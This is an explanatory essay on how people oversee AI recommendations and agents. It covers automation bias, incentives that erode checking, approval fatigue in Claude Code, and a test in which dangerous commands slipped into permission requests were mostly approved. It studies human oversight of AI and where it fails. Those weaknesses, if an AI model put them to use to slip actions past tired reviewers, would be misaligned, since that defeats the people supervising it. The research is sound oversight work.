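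Suppose she gains 5 points for a right decision, loses 1 if she is wrong after accepting the recommendation, and loses 10 if she is wrong after overriding it. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the recommendation is wrong, overriding it is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 10 = −1 point, while accepting it is worth 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.4 points. She would need to be about 71 percent sure of an error before overriding became the better choice, compared with 50 percent if the penalties were equal. More time to read the file wouldn't remove this difference, although it might make her sure enough to override more often.

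Experiments with mock jurors suggest that workers have some reason to worry. In a 2021 study by Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2,000 American adults read about a doctor who either accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, participants judged the doctor more harshly for rejecting the advice than for accepting it. When it had recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice and giving standard treatment didn't protect the doctor in the same way.

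Bernstein and colleagues found a similar effect in 2025, when they asked mock jurors to judge a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. About 73 percent held the radiologist liable if an AI had spotted the bleed, compared with 50 percent if the AI had missed it too. Jurors may be right to distinguish these cases, because an AI's warning is a good reason to look again. But the risk of liability still gives a radiologist who doubts a warning a reason to accept it, particularly if nobody is likely to sue over an unnecessary follow-up scan.

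These participants read short descriptions and decided no real case, so their answers are weak evidence of what courts would do. Joan is also more likely to worry about her manager than about a jury. The Polish clerks' fear of their supervisors and the threat of dismissal at naviHealth are closer to her situation, although neither shows how many decisions staff would have made differently if they had felt safe to disagree.

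### Accountability experiments

Accountability can reduce automation bias, even though fear of blame can also make people accept bad advice. The effect depends on what people expect to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students on simulated flights like those in Skitka's earlier experiment. They told some students that they would have to account for their overall performance, and others for the accuracy of their decisions, their response times or how well they kept the moving target centred. A further group had nothing to account for.

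Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for speed or for tracking the target did not bring the same improvement. Joan's quota resembles accountability for speed.

Accountability for accuracy also applies to both answers. A student who expects to justify every decision has as much reason to worry about following a bad directive as about ignoring a good one. Joan mainly has to account for her overrides, which should push her towards accepting suggestions. This is an inference from Skitka and colleagues' results, as they did not test one-sided accountability.

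Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots they would be accountable made no clear difference to their errors. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. Pilots know they are responsible for their flights, so a researcher's instructions may have added little. The comparison between pilots is weaker evidence than the experiment with students, because careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

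In 2023 Kupfer and colleagues asked people to choose job applicants using an AI system's recommendations. They told one group that the system could make mistakes, told a second group that its members were responsible for the decision, and gave a third only general information. The group warned about mistakes checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, but the group told about its responsibility did not. People who checked more thoroughly tended to make better choices.

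Kupfer and colleagues reminded participants of their responsibility, which was milder than the accountability in the student experiment, where participants expected to justify what they had done. Many offices rely on something closer to the reminder, such as a notice above the "accept" button that the caseworker is responsible for the decision. Joan would see that notice twenty times a day and would have little reason to read it unless somebody sometimes asked her to explain a claim she had accepted.

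## Why more reliable systems are checked less

If Joan's managers responded to the unread files by making the software's recommendations more accurate, fewer mistakes would get past her. But she would also have less reason to look for the remaining mistakes, because each check would be less likely to find one.

The table assumes, as before, that a full check catches 80 percent of errors and that reading a disability file takes twenty minutes.

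| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Errors caught in 1,000 checks | Hours of reading per error caught |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40 | 8 |
| 1% | 8 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 0.8 | 417 |

At an error rate of 5 percent, Joan catches about one error per full day of reading. At 0.1 percent, she would read for more than ten weeks between catches.

Some decline in checking is therefore sensible, but Joan stops checking while the error rate is still high enough that the claimant would want her to continue. Suppose a check takes half a point of effort and her stake is still 10 points. She stops checking once the error rate falls below 6.25 percent, because 0.0625 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.5. The claimant in the earlier example had a stake of 200 points, so for the claimant the same check is worth the effort until the rate falls to about 0.3 percent.

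An upgrade can then make decisions worse. If 7 percent of recommendations are wrong, a check is worth 0.56 points to Joan, so she reads every file and lets through 1.4 wrong decisions per hundred. If the office buys software that is wrong only 5 percent of the time, a check is worth 0.4 points, so she stops reading and lets through all five wrong decisions per hundred. Claimants would be better off than with the old software only if the new error rate were below 1.4 percent.

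Joan would probably not stop so suddenly in real life, and the office may accept a few more errors in exchange for the time she saves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who puts less effort into each project as the AI improves and uses the time to complete more projects. Better AI always raises the pair's total output as long as the worker knows how good the AI is. If the worker overestimates it, effort can fall too far, and over some range a better system lowers total output. Total output can also rise while each person's claim is read less carefully.

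### The contracting paradox

An employer who wants Joan to keep checking could pay her more for being right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, studied what this would take and called their result the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. A firm may then rationally delay adopting a better system, choose a worse one that keeps its staff alert, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, even if a person and an AI working together would give the best results.

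Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, the AI is wrong with probability p, and the worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. She submits the AI's answer unchanged at 0 and catches every error at 1. In their simple example, she catches a share e of the errors and the effort takes ½e² points off her payoff, so each further bit of care is more tiring than the last.

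Suppose the worker earns R points for each correct answer. An answer is wrong only if the AI makes an error and she misses it, which happens with probability p × (1 − e). Her expected gain from each case is therefore:

R × (1 − p + p × e) − ½e²

Increasing e slightly adds p × R to her expected pay for each unit of effort, while the added strain is e per unit. She stops where the two are equal, which gives:

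e = p × R

For her to put in an effort of 0.5 and so catch half the errors, the employer must pay R = 0.5 ÷ p. The table shows the results for 1,000 cases.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Pay per correct answer | Errors caught | Total pay | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 25 | 9,750 | 390 |
| 1% | 50 | 5 | 49,750 | 9,950 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 | 499,750 | 999,500 |

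When the AI's error rate falls to a fifth of its previous level, the employer pays five times as much to catch a fifth as many errors, so each error caught costs about 25 times as much. Nearly all of this money rewards the worker for answers that the AI would have got right without her. At an error rate of 5 percent, she earns almost 10 points per case for effort that costs her an eighth of a point.

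The employer could avoid most of this expense by fining her for mistakes, but in the model, pay can't fall below zero. At an error rate of 1 percent, a fine of 50 points per wrong answer would produce the same effort, and about 0.4 points of basic pay per case would compensate her for the work and the expected fines. One missed error would then cost her the pay for more than 130 cases. Few people would take such a job, and many countries' employment laws would probably forbid it.

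Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond this example. Their first theorem covers workers who care only about their average pay, not how much it varies, and whose pay rises by a fixed amount with each correct answer. To keep effort above a given level, the employer must expect to pay at least C ÷ p, where p is the error rate and C is a constant that depends on that level. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the minimum payment.

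Their second theorem covers any pay rule that rewards correct answers and depends only on which answers were correct, including bonuses for a perfect month, random spot checks and comparisons with colleagues' answers. For a worker who cares only about average pay, the lower bound on the required pay now grows with the logarithm of 1 ÷ p. When the error rate falls from 5 to 1 percent, this bound rises by about half instead of increasing fivefold. The pay actually required may grow faster than the bound, and both grow without limit as errors become rarer.

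When software is rarely wrong, a supervisor learns almost nothing about a worker's effort from random spot checks. If the software is wrong 1 percent of the time and the supervisor redoes a random sample of the worker's cases, about 99 in 100 will be right even if the worker accepted every suggestion without opening a file. Seeded errors, which the employer inserts deliberately, avoid this problem because the employer decides how often they appear.

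*Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) reaches a similar result with a model of the finance industry. In the model, better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks. Success is then weaker evidence of effort, so the firm has to pay more to encourage effort.

These results depend on errors being hard to predict. Suppose the software is wrong in 1 percent of Joan's cases, but all the errors are in the 5 percent of files that contain a foreign medical letter, so one in five of those files has a wrong recommendation. By the formula above, a payment of 2.5 points per correct answer on those files would be enough for an effort of 0.5, and she could leave the rest unchecked. Knowledge at Wharton draws the same lesson for managers, that AI with predictable weaknesses is easier to oversee than AI that is equally reliable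 everywhere.

These models also leave out any personal reason to be careful. If Joan would be ashamed to refuse a sick person's claim by mistake, it will take less to keep her careful than the models imply.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Economists including Susan Athey had argued that giving AI too much authority could reduce people's motivation, which Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* compares to falling asleep at the wheel. The best-known test of this idea is Dell’Acqua's experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which gave some professional recruiters a better AI than others.

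Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through a freelancing website at their usual rates, which averaged about $40 an hour. Each had an hour to review 44 applications for a software engineering job and decide whom to interview, judging only by mathematical ability. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had tested adults' skills, so Dell'Acqua knew each candidate's maths score and could mark every decision right or wrong.

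One group of recruiters, chosen at random, worked without AI. The others saw recommendations from a system that was right about 75, about 85 or more than 99 percent of the time, and they knew from their instructions how accurate their system was. Everyone judged four applications alone and then eight with whatever AI help their group had, with feedback after each one. The results come from the remaining 32 applications, which they judged without feedback. Recruiters had to click a button to reveal each part of an application, so the website could record both how much they opened and how long they took.

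The recruiters had no volume target. They all had the same number of applications and earned nothing extra for working faster, and at 20 or 30 seconds an application they had plenty of time left in the hour. Pressure to finish can't explain why the groups behaved differently, so this is a better test of how reliability affects checking than a study in an office with quotas would be.

The table gives Dell'Acqua's main estimates, which exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For the AI groups, the figures for time, clicks and correct decisions are the average for the group without AI plus the estimated effect of the AI.

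| AI's accuracy | Decisions that followed the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% |
| About 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% |
| Over 99% | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% |

Recruiters followed the system that was 85 percent accurate much more often than the one that was 75 percent accurate, which makes sense because a more accurate system deserves to be followed more. But recruiters with the weaker system agreed with it only 53 percent of the time, which is oddly low. Two judges who are each right 75 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree on about 62 percent of cases. The recruiters agreed less often than that, as if they were deliberately contradicting the system. The direction of the difference is believable, but its exact size deserves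 some caution.

The recruiters with the better AI also spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the weaker one, or over a third less time. But they took about as long as the recruiters who had no AI, so it is at least as accurate to say that the weaker AI slowed people down as that the better one made them less careful. The two AI groups clicked about the same amount, and the small difference could easily be chance, so recruiters with the better AI apparently opened about as much of each application. Those with the weaker AI may have spent the extra time puzzling over recommendations they disagreed with.

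Dell'Acqua concludes that an employer may get better decisions by giving people a worse AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts this. Recruiters with the 75 percent system made the right decision about 75 percent of the time, and those with the 85 percent system about 74 percent of the time, a difference that could well be luck. The difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold only on a second measure, which gave recruiters more credit for a right decision the more confident they were in it. Even that result required adjusting for the recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first four applications, which Dell'Acqua did.

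Collins also points out that one group read that its AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the other read that its AI had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". Collins suspects that these adjectives mattered more than the percentages. The practice rounds would not have shown recruiters clearly how reliable their system was, since over eight applications they could expect to see the weaker system make two mistakes and the stronger one about one. An employer might therefore keep staff alert by describing good software more modestly, without making it worse.

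Collins's most damaging objection is that the 85 percent system alone would have beaten the recruiters who used it by more than ten percentage points, so they would have done better by following every recommendation without opening an application. Dell'Acqua's own analysis suggests that following the better AI more often lowered performance, but that result isn't statistically significant by the usual threshold and can't hold for following it every time. The recruiters may have accepted its errors too readily, but they must also have often overruled it when it was right.

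These objections do least to weaken the finding that people spend less time on each case when the AI is better, and Collins is more optimistic about that finding than about the difference in accuracy. The claim that better AI makes the final decisions worse remains unproven, but it may be true where staff know things the software doesn't. These recruiters had little to add because they were guessing a maths score from a short CV, whereas Joan may notice that a doctor's letter in the file contradicts the recommendation.

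### Less effort when the AI is confident

Dell'Acqua's recruiters each worked with one system throughout. But a single system can also be more reliable on some cases than on others, and its users may adjust their effort from one case to the next. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this by asking people online to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. (This is Nikhil Agarwal, not the Agarwal of the loan studies.)

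In the first stage, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements were true. Beside every statement they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. Agarwal and colleagues had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements marked 70 percent were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and more accurate judgements gave them a better chance of winning another $20.

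People took about 40 percent less time and consulted outside sources less when the AI was certain that a statement was true than when it put the chance at 50 percent. This looks like a sensible use of effort, because a check is most likely to change the answer when the AI is unsure. Some of the difference may arise because statements that are easy for an AI also seem to be slightly easier for people.

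A second stage avoided that difficulty by having the same people judge some statements with the AI's estimate and others without it. When they saw the estimate, they took about 8 percent less time, were 9 percent less likely to report using an outside source, and were 11 percent less likely to click the search link. These reductions are much smaller than the 40 percent in the first stage, partly because they average over statements where the AI was confident and statements where it wasn't.

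Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the drop in effort had only a modest effect on accuracy. Participants were right 72 percent of the time with the AI's estimates and 69 percent without them. The researchers found no benefit in hiding the AI's more confident estimates to keep people working. When the AI was confident, participants lost more by giving its estimate too little weight than by not doing their own research.

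In a 2024 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which used estimates from GPT-4o, people were most useful when the AI was unsure. When it gave statements a 50 percent chance of being true, people judged 62 percent of them correctly, while the AI alone could only have guessed. But better AI is unsure less often. The researchers later calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best arrangement would still send some statements to people, but it would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

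That calculation assumes people would respond to a given level of confidence as they did in 2024. It also concerns statements that anyone can look up, whereas a person who checks a benefits claim may have information no AI has seen, such as what the claimant said on the phone that morning.

### Approving what an AI agent asks to do

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages. Many ask the user for permission before steps that could do damage. The user's position is like Joan's, except that the requests may arrive every few minutes and she has to stop her own work to read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

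Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests but reject 39 percent of its plans for whole tasks, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users therefore don't agree to everything the agent proposes, but the difference doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully. A user may reject a sound plan because it isn't what she had in mind, and most requests to run a command are probably harmless.

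Like Joan's 98 acceptances in 100, the approval rate alone doesn't show how many requests people read. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests.

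The fall from 17 to 5 percent fits the idea that a long run of harmless requests wears down attention. It could also have occurred because testers who approved everything at a glance got through more requests and so made up a larger share of those who reached fifty. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and a bad command in the test environment could not destroy anything of their own. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published these figures when it replaced most permission requests with an automated check. Even so, it is hard to attribute such a low catch rate to these factors alone.

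Users can also turn off approval requests altogether. An Anthropic study from early 2026, as summarised by the website jc-aiwiki, found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for users with at least 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* presents this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual.

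That may be a better use of attention than clicking "approve" a hundred times. But people who have turned off approval requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer supervision. An interruption may also come too late, for example after a command has deleted files.

People who review AI-written code also approve more of it as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects in 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4 percent in the latest tenth. Comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews gives a smaller rise, from 30.1 to 36.8 percent. Reviewers also left 22 percent fewer comments on specific lines of code by the end.

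In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell from 38 percent in January to 29 percent in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient about all code. Yu and colleagues argue that more approvals and fewer comments suggest that reviewers were inspecting the agents' code less. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved. The agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the code got better. They found that approvals rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the date, which is some evidence that better code was not the whole explanation.

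Workers may grant some of these approvals for reasons other than trust in the agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers decide on permissions, suggests that they may approve requests repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving. A survey of developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that trust is the main cause. About two-thirds were very or extremely concerned that an agent might leak personal data or secrets such as passwords, and 73 percent knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Developers who were more concerned, or who knew of such problems, did not consistently approve requests more carefully.

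Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61 percent often approved agents' requests for at least one type of action without looking closely. They may reasonably see the code as their work and the requests as interruptions. The developers were reporting their own habits, though, and those who use agents most may both hear about more incidents and have more requests to deal with.

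Long use of automation may also make people worse at checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies an argument about industrial automation, made by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983, to AI agents. Bainbridge argued that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. A more reliable system already leaves fewer errors to catch, and lack of practice would also lower the chance of catching each one. If Joan's chance fell from 80 to 40 percent, each check would catch half as many errors on average, giving her still less reason to check. Mitchell and colleagues are arguing a position, and they describe the evidence on agents as still emerging.

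Anthropic's automated check resembles one response that Bastani and Cachon predicted, in which a firm relies on AI and accepts occasional failures. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment. The human testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have raised the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. People with their own files at risk might have caught more.

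## How personal investment in the role changes checking

Personal investment is how much a worker cares about the result of her work for reasons other than pay and penalties. The testers who approved dangerous commands had nothing of their own to lose. Joan also loses nothing when a claimant wrongly goes without money, unless it bothers her.

Joan may be invested in a claim because she wants sick people to get the money the rules allow them. She may also see herself as a good caseworker, someone who reads the file. And she may feel that a decision is hers, which is easier when she worked it out herself than when software drafted it. Concern for the result, professional identity and ownership often go together, but they affect checking differently.

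### Adding investment to the stake

Joan's stake was 10 points in the earlier examples. If she also cares about claimants, her concern adds to that stake because being right is worth more to her. The third column of the table uses the example in which she is right 90 percent of the time, the software is right 80 percent of the time and solving a case takes 1.5 points of effort. The last column uses the example in which 5 percent of suggestions are wrong and a check catches 80 percent of errors.

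| Points added by concern | Total stake | Accuracy at which Joan accepts the software's answer | Value of one check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 75% | 0.4 |
| 2.5 | 12.5 | 78% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 15 | 80% | 0.6 |
| 10 | 20 | 82.5% | 0.8 |

When concern doubles her stake, the threshold for accepting the software's answer rises above its 80 percent accuracy, so she solves the case herself. A check that takes half a point of effort becomes worthwhile once her stake passes 12.5 points, so a little concern can be enough to make her check if she was already close to doing so. Concern has much less effect when errors are rare. If only 1 percent of suggestions were wrong, her stake would have to pass 62.5 points before the same check was worthwhile.

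Professional identity can keep a worker checking. Suppose Joan takes pride in reading files and feels 0.6 points better for having read one, whether or not she finds a mistake. That outweighs the half point she loses to the effort of reading, so she will read every file however good the software becomes. The drawback is that she may also spend twenty minutes on each small claim, such as a bus-fare refund.

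Economists modelled both motives at work long before offices had software like Joan's. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) describes workers who share the mission of a school, charity or public agency and so gain personally when its work succeeds. An employer can get them to work hard with smaller bonuses, so it is valuable to match workers to missions they believe in. *Identity and the Economics of Organizations* (Akerlof and Kranton, 2005) describes workers who see themselves as insiders and dislike falling short of what the organisation expects. Outsiders dislike doing more than they must, so the organisation has to pay them more to work hard. Neither model includes automated suggestions, but both suggest that an office with committed staff would need to spend less to get its files read.

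However committed Joan is, if her target leaves no time for checks, she can only do them by missing the target or working late, as some auditors do.

### What workers report about thinking critically

The best-known survey on this subject is *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, by Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025). They asked 319 people, all of whom used tools such as ChatGPT at work at least once a week, for three real examples of that use. Workers said they had thought critically in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59 percent.

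"Critical thinking" covered more than checking. Before answering, participants saw examples such as checking the tone of an email, verifying computer code and looking for bias in an analysis. Some workers also counted setting a clear goal or rewriting their instructions to the AI. But many described checks like those Joan might make. A nurse compared an AI-written leaflet for diabetic patients with her hospital's guidelines, and a lawyer complained about how long it took to verify laws the AI might have invented.

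Lee and colleagues then examined which factors were associated with critical thinking. Workers had rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that the AI could do each task and that they could do it themselves. The coefficient for confidence in the AI was −0.69, so with each extra point, the odds that a worker reported thinking critically fell by roughly half. A 60 percent chance at one level of confidence, for example, would fall to about 43 percent one point higher.

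Self-confidence had the opposite relationship, with a coefficient of 0.26. One more point of self-confidence would raise a 60 percent chance to about 66 percent. Confidence in evaluating the AI's output had a similar coefficient, 0.31. Workers' general tendency to reflect on their work, which they reported in a questionnaire, had a coefficient of 0.52. If the average worker had a 60 percent chance, a worker one standard deviation above average, who is more reflective than roughly five in six people, would have about a 72 percent chance.

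Workers also explained in their own words why they had or hadn't thought critically. The table shows how many of the 319 gave each reason.

| Reason | Workers |
|---|---|
| **For thinking critically** | |
| To avoid bad outcomes | 116 |
| To improve the work | 74 |
| To develop their own skills | 13 |
| **For not doing so, or finding it hard** | |
| Trusted or relied on the AI | 83 |
| Could not get the AI to improve its answer | 72 |
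| Could not judge the answer | 58 |
| Task was trivial | 55 |
| Lack of time | 44 |
| AI's output was secondary to their goal | 14 |
| Checking was not their job | 11 |

One of the 44 who lacked time was a sales worker who had to meet a daily quota or risk dismissal. The worker used AI to save time and said "[I] don't have much room to ponder over the result." One of the 11 wrote marketing campaigns with ChatGPT and left verification to another part of the team. That may be a sensible division of labour if the people checking don't assume the writer has already done it. Joan could likewise assume that the appeals office will catch her mistakes.

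Fear of bad outcomes was the most common reason survey respondents gave for thinking critically, but it isn't always personal investment. The category includes both fear of a penalty and concern about the result. One worker who used ChatGPT for pharmacists' training records double-checked them because a mistake might lead to suspension, whereas someone who worries that a patient will be harmed is invested in the result.

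Nearly twice as many workers mentioned trust in the AI as mentioned lack of time. This doesn't mean trust matters twice as much, because people wrote down whatever came to mind and few may have had a strict quota. The link between confidence and checking is also ambiguous. Workers may check less because they are confident, or they may be confident about tasks the AI does well, where checking is less useful. Lee and colleagues say their analysis doesn't establish causes, and that some participants confused putting less effort into the task with thinking less critically about it.

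The survey also relies on workers' own accounts. Nobody checked whether the AI's answers were correct, so a worker who accepted one without thought may have been right to accept it. The survey didn't measure personal investment either. Its closest measure was the habit of reflection, but a person can be reflective by temperament and care little about a particular job.

The experiment *Bias in the Loop* asked 2,784 participants to verify figures that an AI had extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports, a task that the researchers could mark. Some had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier, so the task could not have shaped those answers. A short summary of the work by Beck, Eckman and colleagues reports that sceptics detected more errors and that people who favoured automation relied too much on the suggestions. This supports the link between confidence and checking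 that Lee and colleagues found, but a sceptic may distrust a machine without caring much about greenhouse gas reports.

### Ownership of work that software has drafted

People who write with AI tend to feel that the text is less their own. In an experiment in *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), people who wrote without AI rated their ownership of the text at 6.19 on average, while those who used AI rated it between 4.5 and 4.7, even though they had to write at least 150 words of instructions. Requiring 200 words instead of 150 made no clear difference.

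How AI text is added to a document also affects the writer's sense of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier studies in which writers felt less ownership when the AI suggested paragraphs rather than sentences, and more when they worked suggestions into the text by hand than when the software inserted them. In another study, people whose AI had written an entire message felt little ownership of it but didn't credit the AI as its author.

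Joan's software gives her the equivalent of an entire message. She might sign a refusal without feeling that either she or the software made it. If a mistake in the software's draft troubles her less than one of her own, she has less reason to look for it. These experiments asked people how they felt about a text and didn't test whether feeling more ownership helped them find errors. People may also feel more attached to their own writing than to a decision that follows from official rules.

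*Designing human and generative AI collaboration* found that giving people a passive part in the early stages of creative work could lower both the quality of the work and their satisfaction with it. Writers who did better to begin with may lose more from being excluded. In a benefits office, this would be a reason to worry most about the best caseworkers, though creative writing is again a loose comparison.

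### Autonomy and meaning in a drone experiment

In *Give Me a Choice*, Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when software limits a person's choices. They asked 274 people online to supervise a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos that ended in an emergency, such as a failing battery, and had seven seconds after each one to choose an action. The screen always listed six actions, but for some participants the AI had greyed out two, four or five of them.

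People left with a single action felt less autonomous than the other groups. They also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six actions did, and this gap grew during the session. They made the best decisions because the one action left was always the right one. An office that judged the software only by the number of correct decisions would therefore favour the version that made the work feel least meaningful.

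Among the people who had a choice, each extra point of felt autonomy on a seven-point scale went with about 5 percentage points more correct decisions. People who found the task more meaningful were no more accurate, but they took about 0.07 seconds longer to decide for each point of meaningfulness.

Feeling autonomous may be a result of doing well rather than a cause of it. Participants learned after every choice whether the drone had survived, and those who kept saving it may well have come to feel in control. The experiment also can't show whether autonomy or meaning helps people notice bad advice, because the AI never ruled out the right action in the nine rounds that counted.

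Workers who lose their discretion may try to get it back. Faas and colleagues describe a case study by Strich and others of loan officers whose main task had become entering information into an AI system and passing on its decisions. Some began altering the information to influence the result. These officers evidently still cared about the outcome, or at least about having a say in it. But entering false information is a poor substitute for an override, because it hides the disagreement and corrupts the record.

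### Motivation after working with AI

Using AI for one task may affect how people feel about the next. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran four online experiments with 3,562 participants for *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation*. The tasks included writing Facebook posts, brainstorming and drafting emails, according to the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. People did better work with AI, but the improvement disappeared when they moved to a task without it.

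When workers switched to working without AI, they felt more in control, but their motivation fell by 11 percent and their boredom rose by 20 percent, according to Braun (2025), in *AI can immediately boost worker productivity*. Holstein and colleagues cite this work as a sign that AI advice can change workers' motives in ways that ordinary pay schemes don't account for.

Something similar might happen when Joan goes from accepting easy recommendations to reading a difficult file. If the reading now bores her more, checking takes more effort even though the file is no longer than before. However, the experiments didn't measure checking, and motivation fell when people stopped using AI, whereas Joan would still have the recommendation in front of her while she read.

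### Checking hard and still missing the error

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes a framework from work by Sterz and others in which a supervisor of AI must be motivated, have the power to intervene, know enough to recognise a problem and be in a fit state to act. Joan could therefore care deeply about a claimant and still miss an error in a medical letter she doesn't understand.

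Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed this in computer coding in *Looks Fine to Me*. They asked 36 people who knew Python to complete six short tasks with an AI agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the study's automatic tests didn't detect. The participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, and they could read the code, run their own examples or question the agent.

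They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes, or 39 percent. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory tests, so most of the failures happened despite an extra check. Often they checked the wrong thing. In 23 cases they made a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own work.

One task shows why a general check could fail. The program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A participant could expose the mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero, but not by running the code again on charges alone. In five of the 35 cases where participants produced evidence that could have revealed the mistake, they didn't recognise what it meant.

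Participants also rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they had failed to fix the mistake. The six self-rated beginners fixed 17 percent of the mistakes and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though both groups were small. Training somebody like Joan in what to look for might therefore achieve more than appealing to her conscience.

Effort still mattered. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although repairing the code would have taken some of the extra time. Most of the 16 people who caught one hidden mistake and missed the other said they had been more thorough on the task where they caught it. One participant said the tasks "felt low stakes" and so didn't seem to deserve as much effort. Dissanayake and colleagues had earlier interviewed 12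 other people, who said that interest in a task, its importance and the time available all affected how closely people examined an AI's work.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 18 of 35 hidden mistakes, compared with 10 of 36 before. They were no more likely to go beyond the compulsory tests, but they aimed their checks better and interpreted the results better. One participant reported becoming more thorough after discovering a failure on a task that had seemed to go well. Wounded pride may partly explain the improvement, but so may practice from the first three tasks.

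### Invested workers who reject good advice

If Joan overestimates her own judgement, caring more can make her decisions worse. Suppose she believes she is right 90 percent of the time but is right only 75 percent of the time, while the software is right 80 percent of the time. When her stake is 10, she accepts the software's answers, and 80 percent of claimants get the right decision. If her stake rises to 20, she does the work herself, and that share falls to 75 percent.

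*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites studies in which professionals in hiring, radiology and pretrial courts underused AI recommendations. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment also often overruled advice that was better than their own judgement. These findings don't prove that the professionals resisted because they were invested in their work. They may have had information the software lacked, or misjudged how good it was.

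Another possible cause is overconfidence in one's own information. In the fact-checking experiment described earlier, Agarwal and colleagues compared how people revised their opinions with how they should have revised them under the rules of probability. People gave about the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to what they already thought or had found out for themselves. Mistakes in combining the two sources accounted for at least 7.7 percent of their wrong answers.

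Suppose Joan is reviewing a benefits claim with software that is right nine times in ten, and she finds an odd sentence in the doctor's letter. If such a sentence is three times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right, the odds of an error rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or a 25 percent chance. If she can't investigate further, she should accept the recommendation. But if she treats the sentence as twenty times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong, the odds become 20:9, or about a 69 percent chance, and she overrides it. She could make this mistake even if she fully trusted the software's record.

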